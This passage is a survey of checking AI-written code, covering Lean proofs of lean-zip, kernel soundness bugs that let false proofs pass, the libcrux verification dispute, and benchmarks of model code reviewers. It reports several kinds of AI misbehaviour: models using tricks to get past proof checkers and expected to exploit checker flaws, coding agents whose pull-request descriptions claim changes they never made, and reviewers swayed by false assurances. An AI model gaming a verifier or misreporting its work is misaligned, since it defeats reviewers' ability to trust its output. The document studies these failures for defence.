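Compression suits this approach because its main requirement can be stated in one sentence. Early in 2026, Claude agents rebuilt the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that it worked, with little human guidance. According to De Moura, the main theorem of the new library, lean-zip, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at any compression level, for any data smaller than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte).

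This theorem would also hold if the compressor stored its input unchanged and the decompressor returned it. lean-zip certainly does more than that, since the agents also proved other properties and the library passed zlib's existing tests. But the main theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

Kiran Gopinathan describes trying to break the verified library in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes. He removed all the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't learn it was verified and give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. It ran the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. It found no memory fault in the library's own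 Lean code, but it did find two other bugs.

One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested memory for an array, the runtime added a few bytes to the requested size. If the request was enormous, the sum overflowed to a small number, like the average described earlier, and the program could then write outside the memory it had received. When Gopinathan published his post, every version of Lean had this fault and a fix was awaiting approval.

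The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. It reserved as much memory as the file's header specified, without checking that number against the file's real size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check first.

The absence of memory faults is impressive for a compression library, but it isn't all due to the proofs. Lean's type system prevents most such faults even in code without theorems, and the tests looked for crashes more than for wrong output. A case that Gopinathan cites is better evidence that proofs work. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested the verified C compiler CompCert and found some bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation stages.

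### False proofs that passed the checker

A bug in the runtime can crash a program, but a bug in the kernel can make Lean accept a false theorem. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an author who can get a single contradiction past the kernel can "prove" that any program meets any specification.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the supposed disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

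Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug three days later. De Moura attributes the bug to a missing check, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. While processing one kind of data type definition, the kernel dropped some of the definition's parameters before checking their types. The developers submitted a fix within an hour of the report, and version 4.32.2 included it, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

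Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but an unrelated bug caused it to accept the false proof too. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. The checker lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Two checkers therefore give much less protection than they seem to if one is out of date or derived from the other.

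The Collatz bug was one of several that summer:

- A week earlier, as the notes from Lean (2026) on version 4.32.1 explain, the developers had repaired a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In September, the notes from Lean (2026) on version 4.34.0 listed repairs for three more routes to a false proof, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and the third was in the runtime. Nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of the kernel bugs. The developers added further checks to the kernel as well as repairing the bugs.
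- The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented an absurdly short "proof" of a theorem whose real proof is famously long. The kernel's logic was not at fault this time. The problem was in a function that cuts up text, and version 4.34 corrected it.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reaction to the Collatz case, points out that people have found bugs similar to Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

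An author who is honestly trying to prove something is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. The September bugs, for example, all needed deliberately constructed input. But a model may produce such input if it has learned that only passing the check counts. Bursuc and colleagues had to filter out tricks that models used to get around the verifier. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that models trained to get past a flawed proof checker will learn to exploit its flaws, and its authors have announced a public wager on this. De Moura seems to expect more incidents too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his comment on the Collatz bug: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

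### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen promotes its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified, but people disagree about what Cryspen had proved. On some platforms, a replacement for a processor-specific instruction gave wrong results, so the library's encryption code produced wrong output. Cryspen's security advisory named the internal component that contained the instruction. Symbolic Software (2026), a security consultancy, objected that the distinction between the component and the library means nothing to people whose encryption had failed, and that few of them would notice an advisory about a component they had never heard of.

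The consultancy published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries in February 2026. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), the consultancy's founder, Nadim Kobeissi, presents them as examples of false assurance.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that the company always explains what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions. He agreed that it is important to be precise about such guarantees and wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation. He also claimed that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

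Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with three errors. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. One of these concerns a formula that expands a compressed number x of d bits. The official standard multiplies x by 3,329, adds 2^(d−1) so that the result rounds correctly, and divides by 2^d. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression. With x = 0 and d = 1, the two versions give

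standard: (0 × 3,329 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, rounded down to 0

Cryspen's specification: (0 × 3,329 + 1,664) / 2 = 832

The code that users ran had the correct formula, so a completed proof attempt would have failed and exposed the error in the specification. But the project's build settings made the checker accept the relevant module without checking it. The third error was a statement, used in a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. It survived because the default build also skipped the proofs in its module, although Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

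Symbolic Software published a one-line correction for each of the three. It also complains that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed repairs for the earlier vulnerabilities, then adopted them four days later.

Both sides have a point. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code, which fits Cryspen's view that most of the problems were outside the proofs. But a user who relied on the documentation couldn't have known where the proofs ended, and the specification errors show that some of the advertised proofs did not exist. According to the same post, Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

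### Checks before accepting a proof

Reviewers can catch many of these problems with published checks. The Lean manual's guide to validating proofs arranges its checks in order of strength:

| Check | What it adds | What the reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the editor's double check marks | Shows that the kernel accepted this theorem | The imported libraries, including any unfinished proofs in them |
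| List the axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra assumptions anywhere underneath | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Recheck with lean4checker | Catches theorems that somebody added without a kernel check | That nobody has changed what the theorem's words mean |
| Use comparator | Compares the theorem with the reviewer's own copy and builds the proof in a sandbox | The kernel, the sandbox, the tool itself and the reviewer's copy |

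Comparator is worth using on an AI-written proof for its sandbox alone. Building a Lean project can run its author's code on the reviewer's computer before the reviewer has checked the proof. The guide treats any unreviewed AI-generated proof as potentially malicious, though it recommends comparator only for high-risk cases.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The guide names three standard ones that are harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and sorryAx means part of the proof is missing. In Verus, the author can likewise tell the verifier to assume a fact or trust a function without checking it. Xie and colleagues used a setting that forbids this.

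Comparator originally used only Lean's own kernel, but it can now also run nanoda, according to the Lean project's page for the tool. Running an outside checker is worthwhile because some of the kernel bugs described in the Lean release notes on the summer's repairs got past comparator without one. A slide deck from Lean (2026) lists several more checkers and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. The reviewer should update every checker first, since a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof.

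None of these tools can check whether the theorem is the right one or covers the whole program. For lean-zip, a list of source files with the theorems that apply to each would have shown that the archive parser had none. For libcrux, the reviewer would also have had to look at the build settings and confirm that the checker examined each module. Anything outside the proof, including wrappers and parsers, then needs an ordinary review.

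### Whether proof can be the main safeguard

De Moura wants proof to become the normal way of accepting AI-written software. He argues that models write code faster than people can review it, and that the same models are making proofs easier to produce. He also points out that an attacker can study a fixed set of tests and plant a bug that the tests don't catch. His example is an encryption library in which the time a calculation takes depends slightly on the secret key. The output is correct and every test passes, but someone who measures the timing may be able to work out the key. A proof that the timing never depends on the key would rule this out.

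Max Tegmark, who co-authored the vericoding benchmark, went further with Steve Omohundro in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that people can control powerful AI only by building both the AI and its hardware to provably meet human requirements. The hardware they proposed would run only code that came with a suitable proof.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and that we have no sufficiently complete model of the physical world. Even with good models, we couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough to guarantee the outcome of an AI system's actions. For the infusion pump, a proof can establish that the software calculates the right motor speed for every permitted dose and body weight, but not that the nurse entered the right weight or that the tube isn't blocked.

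One reply is that a proof can be useful without covering the patient. If the conversion routine is proved correct, people can concentrate on the nurse and the tube. De Moura adds that writing a formal specification forces people to state their assumptions, so that after a failure they can see which one was wrong. This works only for assumptions that somebody thought to write down, and the lean-zip theorem didn't mention the runtime's memory function. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" also looks too strong after the Lean bugs of that summer.

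Dickson's objection is strongest against plans to prove that an entire AI system is safe. It matters less for a compression routine or the rules that decide who may open a file, because nearly everything relevant is inside the software. De Moura reports that Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, its system for such access rules. He also concedes that zlib is a simpler target than a database or a distributed system.

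The web shop's migration falls in between. Somebody could specify that the script must remove one named column and leave all other data unchanged, and a model could probably prove that the script does this. That would help the reviewer by ruling out damage to the orders table. But the agent proposed the migration because the column seemed unused, and a search of the code can't reveal that the shop's accountant copies it into a spreadsheet every month.

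## Using AI models to read code for faults

A model reviewer is an AI model used to judge code, a plan or an action. It can compare code with a requirement in ordinary English, so nobody has to write a rule or a formal specification. It wouldn't know about relevant information outside the code, such as an accountant's spreadsheet, but in recent tests the best model reviewers caught about three quarters of the known faults in real changes. They worked mostly by reading, so they should keep much of this ability when the code can't be run.

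### How a model reviews a change

In the simplest setup, the model receives the diff and writes its comments in a single reply. Many current model reviewers are agents that can also open other files. Suppose the web shop's change deletes the supposedly unused customer field from the code. The reviewer reads the diff and the description, then searches the repository (all the project's files) for the field's name. It finds the name in a function that exports customer records, checks what calls that function, and finds that a nightly job still does. It then writes a finding that explains where the fault is, when it occurs and what harm it does. The finished review lists the findings, most serious first.

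In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how ten models reviewed code for faults. The models opened files in about 39% of their steps, searched in 36%, and ran code in only 8%. The length of reviews varied by model, with a median of 17 steps for GPT-5.6 sol and 35 for Claude Opus 5.

Unlike a static analysis tool, a model may give different answers to the same question. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked two early Gemini models about a loop that searches a piece of text and continues while this condition holds:

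```
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

The program evaluates the left half of the condition first, so it reads position i before checking that i is within the text. If the search starts past the end, that first read is outside the text. In several runs the models judged the loop safe because it included a length check. In others they found that safety depended on where the search started.

### Comparing two patches by reading

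*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) reports the most direct test of judging code without running it. The researchers gave a model two patches, which are changes meant to fix a problem, and asked whether the project's tests would give the same results with either patch. The model could search and read the repository for up to 100 steps, and could run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves. It couldn't run the project's code or tests, and the researchers left the dependencies uninstalled.

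In one condition the model reasoned however it liked. In the other it had to fill in a template:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each relevant test, follow the code with each patch in place and predict whether the test passes.
3. Name a test whose result differs, or explain why there isn't one.
4. Draw the conclusion from these statements.

One pair of patches shows why this helps. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, had a bug in how it wrote two-digit years before the year 1000. The year 476 should come out as "76". Patch 1 replaced the faulty line with this:

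```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Patch 2 instead divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder, which for 476 is 76. Patch 1 also seems to produce 76, because Python's built-in format function would pad 476 to "0476" and the rest of the line would keep the last two characters. Without the template, the model reasoned this way and declared the patches equivalent.

The template required the model to follow the call, so it looked up where `format` was defined. Django defines its own function with that name about 340 lines down in the same file, which someone reading only the two patches could hardly have known. Python looks for a name in the current file before the built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls Django's version, which expects a date. That function tries to read the day from the number 476 and crashes. The test for years before 1000 therefore fails with Patch 1 and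 passes with Patch 2.

Ugare and Chandra chose 170 hard pairs, many of which looked alike although only one of the two patches worked. Claude Opus 4.5 gave these results:

| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs judged correctly | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Different pairs judged correctly | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

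The percentages are consistent with a set of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 pairs whose members differ. If so, the template cut false alarms from 22 to 7, but missed differences only from 15 to 12. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising harmless differences, whereas a person deciding whether to approve code probably worries more about harmful ones.

In a second test, Opus 4.5 judged whether each of 200 agent-written patches, half of them correct, was equivalent to the project's own fix. It judged 86% correctly from a single reading of the patches and the problem description. Letting it explore the repository raised this only to 87%, but exploring with the template raised it to 93%. A program that only measured how similar the two texts were reached 73%.

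The remaining mistakes were mainly of three kinds:

- The model assumed what a function did without following the code all the way through, although the template required it.
- The source code of an outside library was missing, and the model guessed a function's behaviour from its name.
- The model noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it wouldn't affect the tests.

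Sistla and colleagues had seen similar mistakes in older models. To catch them, they translated the model's claims into logical statements and had a program check whether the conclusion followed. This caught six of eight wrong verdicts on whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The program didn't check whether the claims were true of the code, so a wrong verdict could still pass if it followed from a false claim about a library.

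The template can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a separate set of questions about code, Opus 4.5 traced five functions and concluded that a check was necessary, but it missed that code further along already handled the case.

The 93% does not measure performance in ordinary code review, because the model had the correct fix to compare with and could read the tests that would decide the answer. A reviewer of a new change usually has no correct version, and the tests may be poor or missing. Two patches also counted as equivalent if they gave the same test results, even if they behaved differently on every untested input.

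Another of Ugare and Chandra's tasks is somewhat closer to review. The model had to find the faulty lines in a Java project, given a failing test but no error message. Across 90 bugs, Opus 4.5's top five guesses covered every faulty location 47.8% of the time with the template and 43.3% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with the template (30.0%) than without it (31.1%).

### Why repairing known bugs is weak evidence

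Lin and colleagues found that commercial agents lost only 1.25 percentage points when told not to run tests. In their experiment, three agents made 3,000 repair attempts under five sets of rules about running code. Comparing the strictest rules with the loosest gives 600 pairs of attempts. In 29 pairs, the agent succeeded only when it was allowed to run code, and in 24 it succeeded only under the strictest rules.

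This is still weak evidence about review, because the agents started with a bug report that described the problem. When a commercial agent repaired a bug successfully, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, whether or not it could run code. A reviewer has no bug report and has to find out whether there is a fault at all. If there isn't, the reviewer must recognise that and stop looking, which the agents were not asked to do.

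Running code may have helped so little because the agents ran the wrong things. About half of the runs Claude Code made before its first edit gave no useful clue to where the bug was. Better tests might have helped more, so the result doesn't show that reading code is nearly as good as testing it.

### Finding bugs in real changes

Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench, a collection of code review tasks that don't include bug reports. It contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers spotted half of the bugs before the changes were merged. The other half were found after merging, and the researchers used the history of the repaired lines to trace each bug to the change that introduced it.

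The researchers gave the model reviewer the project as it stood at the time, the change, and the author's title and description, but didn't tell it that there was a bug. Three other models compared its findings with the known bug and decided by majority vote whether any finding matched. The researchers checked 40 of these decisions by hand and agreed with almost all of them. They also checked 40 of the bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable from what the reviewer received.

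Claude Opus 5 did best, with 71.9% of the bugs among its first five findings. Its recall was 79.6% for bugs found before merge and 64.2% for those found later, which is unsurprising because human reviewers had already missed the later ones. Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, caught 47.7% overall. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

All these reviewers could run the code. They rarely did, but running it sometimes mattered. In one case, Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small test project to prove that a file was missing from the finished program. The benchmark therefore only approximates what models can achieve by reading alone, and the same models would probably do slightly worse if they couldn't run anything.

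The researchers also built 800 tasks from two very large proprietary repositories at one company, and scores there fell by as much as 25.5%. About a fifth of the gap arose because only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The models may well have seen the public projects and their later fixes in training, but they can't have seen the proprietary code. Recall on private code is likely to be lower than the headline figure.

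To see what makes a miss more likely, Yang, He and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results. It gives an odds ratio for each feature. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 70% chance of catching a bug means odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. For a change that itself fixes a bug, the odds ratio is 0.521 compared with one that adds a feature:

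2.33 × 0.521 ≈ 1.22, and 1.22 / (1 + 1.22) ≈ 55%

The last column below applies the same calculation to the other features.

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 86% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 82% |
| The change mixes more kinds of edit, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 65% |
| The change is much larger (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.591 | 58% |
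| The change fixes another bug | 0.521 | 55% |
| The bug affects ease of use rather than function | 0.454 | 51% |

The programming language and the size of the whole project made no clear difference. The results are associations in past data, so splitting a large change into small ones may not help as much as the table suggests. Splitting is still sensible, and it helps human readers too.

When the AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Among the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews opened the faulty file, 80.2% commented on it, and 56.2% identified the bug. Finding some of the missed bugs required knowledge of a library or of distant parts of the project. In a few other cases, a comment or description by the code's author misled the models.

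### Results from newer models

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models released since then on 265 security flaws from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser. For nearly all of the flaws, the model was given the original change that had introduced the flaw. It scored only if it correctly explained the cause.

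| Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be chance. Progress between generations is clearer. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Memory of the published fixes doesn't seem to explain much of the success, because the share of flaws found was not clearly lower for those fixed after a model's training data ended.

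As in CRBugBench, most misses (68%) were wrong diagnoses, in which the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program pointing to memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported that the program never released the memory, nearly the opposite of the real fault, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

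Such a comment may still help if it leads a person to the right lines. But when the models reviewed versions with the fault repaired, about three quarters of the reviews still raised something in the same file. A comment near a fault is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected it. An author who follows the wrong diagnosis may also leave the fault in place.

All eight models missed 23 of the flaws, most of them logic errors. That is far more than they would have all missed if their mistakes had been independent. On average, the models found about half of the logic errors but nearly three quarters of the memory faults. This difference matters for the infusion pump, where a wrong formula is a more likely danger than a memory fault that static analysis tools can also detect.

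Neither benchmark measures precision, because nobody has checked whether the findings that don't match the known fault are false alarms or other real faults. Opus 5 wrote about six findings for each CRBugBench change, so the person deciding on a change has several findings to check and will seldom see a review with none.

A review system can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects, so its recall, the share of known defects it finds, has to be measured separately. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 changes with known defects. Most of the systems were older models given only the diff. Judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

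Companies can run such tests on their own code. DoorDash, the delivery company, compared reviewers on 105 cases, giving serious faults more weight than minor ones. Its own system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scout for the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, reached a weighted recall of 53.6%, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 without a scout. The pairing with the highest recall used the newer Claude Fable 5 as the reviewer.

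### Deciding which findings to raise

Most review products deliberately keep quiet about some of their suspicions. OpenAI's reviewer, which checks every pull request inside the company, is a well-documented example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision. A finding is worth raising if this quantity is above zero:

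P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. C(saved) is the cost that a correct finding avoids, C(verification) is the cost of a person checking it, and C(false alarm) is the damage done by a wrong one. Solving for the probability shows how sure the reviewer should be before it speaks:

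P(correct) > (C(verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm))

Suppose checking a finding takes half an hour, and we count the lost trust and attention from a false alarm as another half hour. If the bug would waste two hours, the finding is worth reading if it is at least 40% likely to be right, because (0.5 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.4. If the bug is in an infusion pump and we count the harm as 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so almost any specific suspicion is worth reading.

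An AI reviewer with settings meant for everyday work reports too few possible faults when the code can't safely be run. OpenAI's reviewer commented on only 36% of the pull requests that its coding agent Codex wrote entirely by itself, and the lack of comments on the rest is little evidence that they were safe for a pump. Trębacz and colleagues let users write instructions that set how much is reported, from only the most certain and critical faults to as much as possible.

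Other measurements support asking for more findings. When Yang, He and colleagues told GPT-5.6 sol to be comprehensive, its recall within five findings rose by 5.3 percentage points at a similar cost. Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists, gained almost nothing. Reading past the fifth finding did help with Opus 5, since its first ten contained 86.0% of the bugs found before merge, compared with 79.6% for the first five. But when Yang, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside OpenAI's security plugin, it found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than without it, mostly because of runs in which it reported nothing.

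It is easy to underestimate the work of checking a review comment. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes dismissing a comment on some old code and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to judge those on code they didn't maintain. So even a correct comment can fail to prevent a fault if the person reading it has only a few minutes to check it.

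Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also found that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. They added repository access and execution together, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with repository access alone.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

If checking code takes less skill or effort than writing it, people could rely on models to review work they couldn't review themselves. Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking can take less effort, because a model may have to search through many possible designs to write a correct change but needs only a few well-chosen guesses and tests to refute a faulty one.

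In one test, researchers limited how much GPT-5.1-Codex could think before it answered. Even with a small fraction of the effort that had gone into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious faults. When thinking time was cut, recall fell faster on code that Codex had written than on human code, so limiting review to save money may be riskier for AI-written changes. The test included only faults that an earlier model reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it left out whatever model reviewers tend to overlook. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so the writer and reviewer may have the same blind spots.

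The argument is strongest when the reviewer wants to reject a change. Approving one is harder because, as when dismissing a static analysis warning, the reviewer has to show that no input can cause a fault. Ordinary code comes without a proof of this, so the reviewer has to work out why it is true.

Checking also seems to be harder when the reviewer has less to compare the code with. Given a correct fix, Opus 4.5 judged 93% of patches correctly. Given only the change and its description, the best models find around three quarters of the known faults. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had models search 20 complete projects for bugs, without a change to review. The best result covered 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A panel of models and a human check judged most of the reported bugs to be real, but they were largely different from the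 ones that the maintainers fixed. These studies used different models and scores, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order is consistent with vaguer questions being harder to answer.

GPT-5.2's results on both tasks allow a more direct comparison. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, it repaired about three quarters of the bugs that people had reported to it. When it reviewed code changes in CR-Bench-v2, which draws on the same collection of bugs, it noticed about a third of the bugs those changes had introduced. Pereira and colleagues warn against comparing such rates directly, and GPT-5.2 saw only the diff when reviewing but could explore the project when repairing. Even so, these results give little reason to think that finding an unreported bug is easier than fixing a reported one.

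A check can help even when the model that wrote the patch does the checking. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, hid the bug report and asked a model to work out from a finished patch what problem it was meant to solve. They compared the answer with the real report and sent the patch back for revision if the two didn't match. Without running any tests, this check raised the share of bugs solved by 7.0 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and by 3.6 with MiniMax-2.5. Simply asking the model to criticise and improve its own work helped less.

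The claim that checking is easier therefore holds best for narrow questions with something definite to check against. For the web shop, a model reviewer can probably answer "Does any remaining code read this column?" well. "Is this migration safe?" is much harder, and the answer may depend on facts that the reviewer never receives.

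## Choosing what the model reviewer is shown

A model reviewer can use only the facts it receives, so somebody has to choose what to show it besides the change itself. The options include other parts of the code, comments, the author's description, earlier verdicts and reports from static analysis tools. Any of these may help reveal a fault, but any may also be wrong, and models tend to believe false claims that code is safe more readily than false claims that it is dangerous.

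### Facts outside the changed code

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 summaries of known vulnerabilities in 138 functions and asked whether each function's own text was enough to establish the flaw. For 99 functions (72%), the model judged that it was not. In 60% of those cases, the missing fact was in a function that the vulnerable one called, and in 19% it was in the code that called the vulnerable function. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), all 151 vulnerable functions in the sample needed outside context.

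One example is a function in PJSIP, a library for internet calls, that reads the character at the current position in a piece of text and moves the position forward. Its few lines look harmless. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to know that a caller can move the position past the end of the text.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in the database program MariaDB. A one-line function for checking whether an expression was constant always returned true. This was a security flaw only because another part of the program relied on the result when rearranging queries, and could then crash.

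### When extra context gets in the way

Adding nearby code to a model's input can make the model less accurate. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* added callers, called functions and global variables to the input of two small code models. Accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Those models could take in only about a page or two of code, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

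*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight larger models on 100 pull requests. Each model reviewed the diff with a short summary, then with some surrounding code added, and then with an outline of the tests added as well. All eight scored lower with either of the fuller versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's combined score, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.12 out of 1. Kumar recommends showing the model only the diff.

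That advice probably doesn't apply to agents that can search the repository, an ability that seemed to help OpenAI's reviewer. Kumar's models had to work with whatever the package contained, whereas an agent can look up the one function it needs. *Graph Is the Verifier* offers some support for this. It describes a small model trained to query a map of the project's code. After further training, the model made fewer, better-chosen queries, with the average falling from 7.6 to 4.3, and the share of vulnerable and repaired pairs it judged correctly rose by 11.4 points.

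### Comments and descriptions

Code comments seem to make little difference to how many flaws a model reviewer finds. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each. Adding accurate comments changed five commercial models' detection rates by at most three percentage points, although these models already found about nine in ten flaws without comments and had little room to improve. Deleting comments as a precaution isn't clearly worthwhile. One model found 93% of the flaws with comments left in, including misleading ones, and 89% after Thornton removed them, but this difference may be due to chance. Misleading text beside code can still shift a model's verdict, and studies disagree on how far this holds for the strongest models.

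The author's description is harder to leave out. *LAURA* (2025) argues for including it because it explains the purpose of the change. A model can't judge whether the web shop's migration drops the right column without being told which column the shop wants to remove.

But the description may not match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true rate may be higher, since their automatic test caught only 55% of the mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes that the agent had made.

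The web shop's agent could easily make the first mistake by writing that it had removed every use of the customer field when the nightly export still read that field. The reviewer can use the description to learn what the change should do, but still has to check whether the change does it.

### True and false notes about the same code

Reports from static analysis tools are harder to doubt, because they look like the results of a check already done. In *Trusting the Tool*, ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao tested how models treat such reports. They paired vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions, and wrote an analyser that produces notes about each risky operation. Each note lists the conditions that always hold when the program reaches the operation, and anything the function fails to guarantee.

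The models then judged the same functions with different notes:

| Notes shown | Versions | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 374 |
| All true notes | Both | 374 |
| True notes about operations near the repair | Both | 189 |
| True concerns about other operations | Both | 183 |
| False assurances that a missing check exists | Vulnerable | 83 |
| False alarms that an existing check is missing or doesn't help | Repaired | 97 |

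A model could refute each false note by reading the function. The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a note being false from the effect of having a note at all. The whole study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about two points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Models did better in Thornton's experiment, where they found 96.9% of the flaws when given a static analysis tool's findings to verify. But Thornton had chosen flaws that such tools could detect, so the findings were unusually good hints, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

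False assurances caused several models to miss more vulnerable functions. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Detection also fell significantly for four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later. The largest drop was 19 points, for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3.

False alarms mostly did no harm, and some helped. Deepseek-chat correctly judged 67% of the repaired functions safe when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. Judging by its answers, this may be because after an alarm it typically went to the operation, found the supposedly missing check, and concluded that the code was safe. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact. It disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%.

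When the researchers asked the model in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem was that it hadn't verified the claims, much as people can stop verifying when they rely on automated advice. Assurances may also be somewhat harder to refute, because confirming that a check is missing from the code can mean reading the whole function, while one line is enough to show that it exists.

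### Measuring deference by direction

Accuracy alone can hide how much a model's verdicts depend on its notes. A hypothetical model might wrongly flag 98 of 100 repaired functions even when its notes are true. If false alarms in the notes led it to flag all 100, its accuracy on these functions would fall by only two points. Another model that wrongly flags 30 when its notes are true could lose 70 points in the same way.

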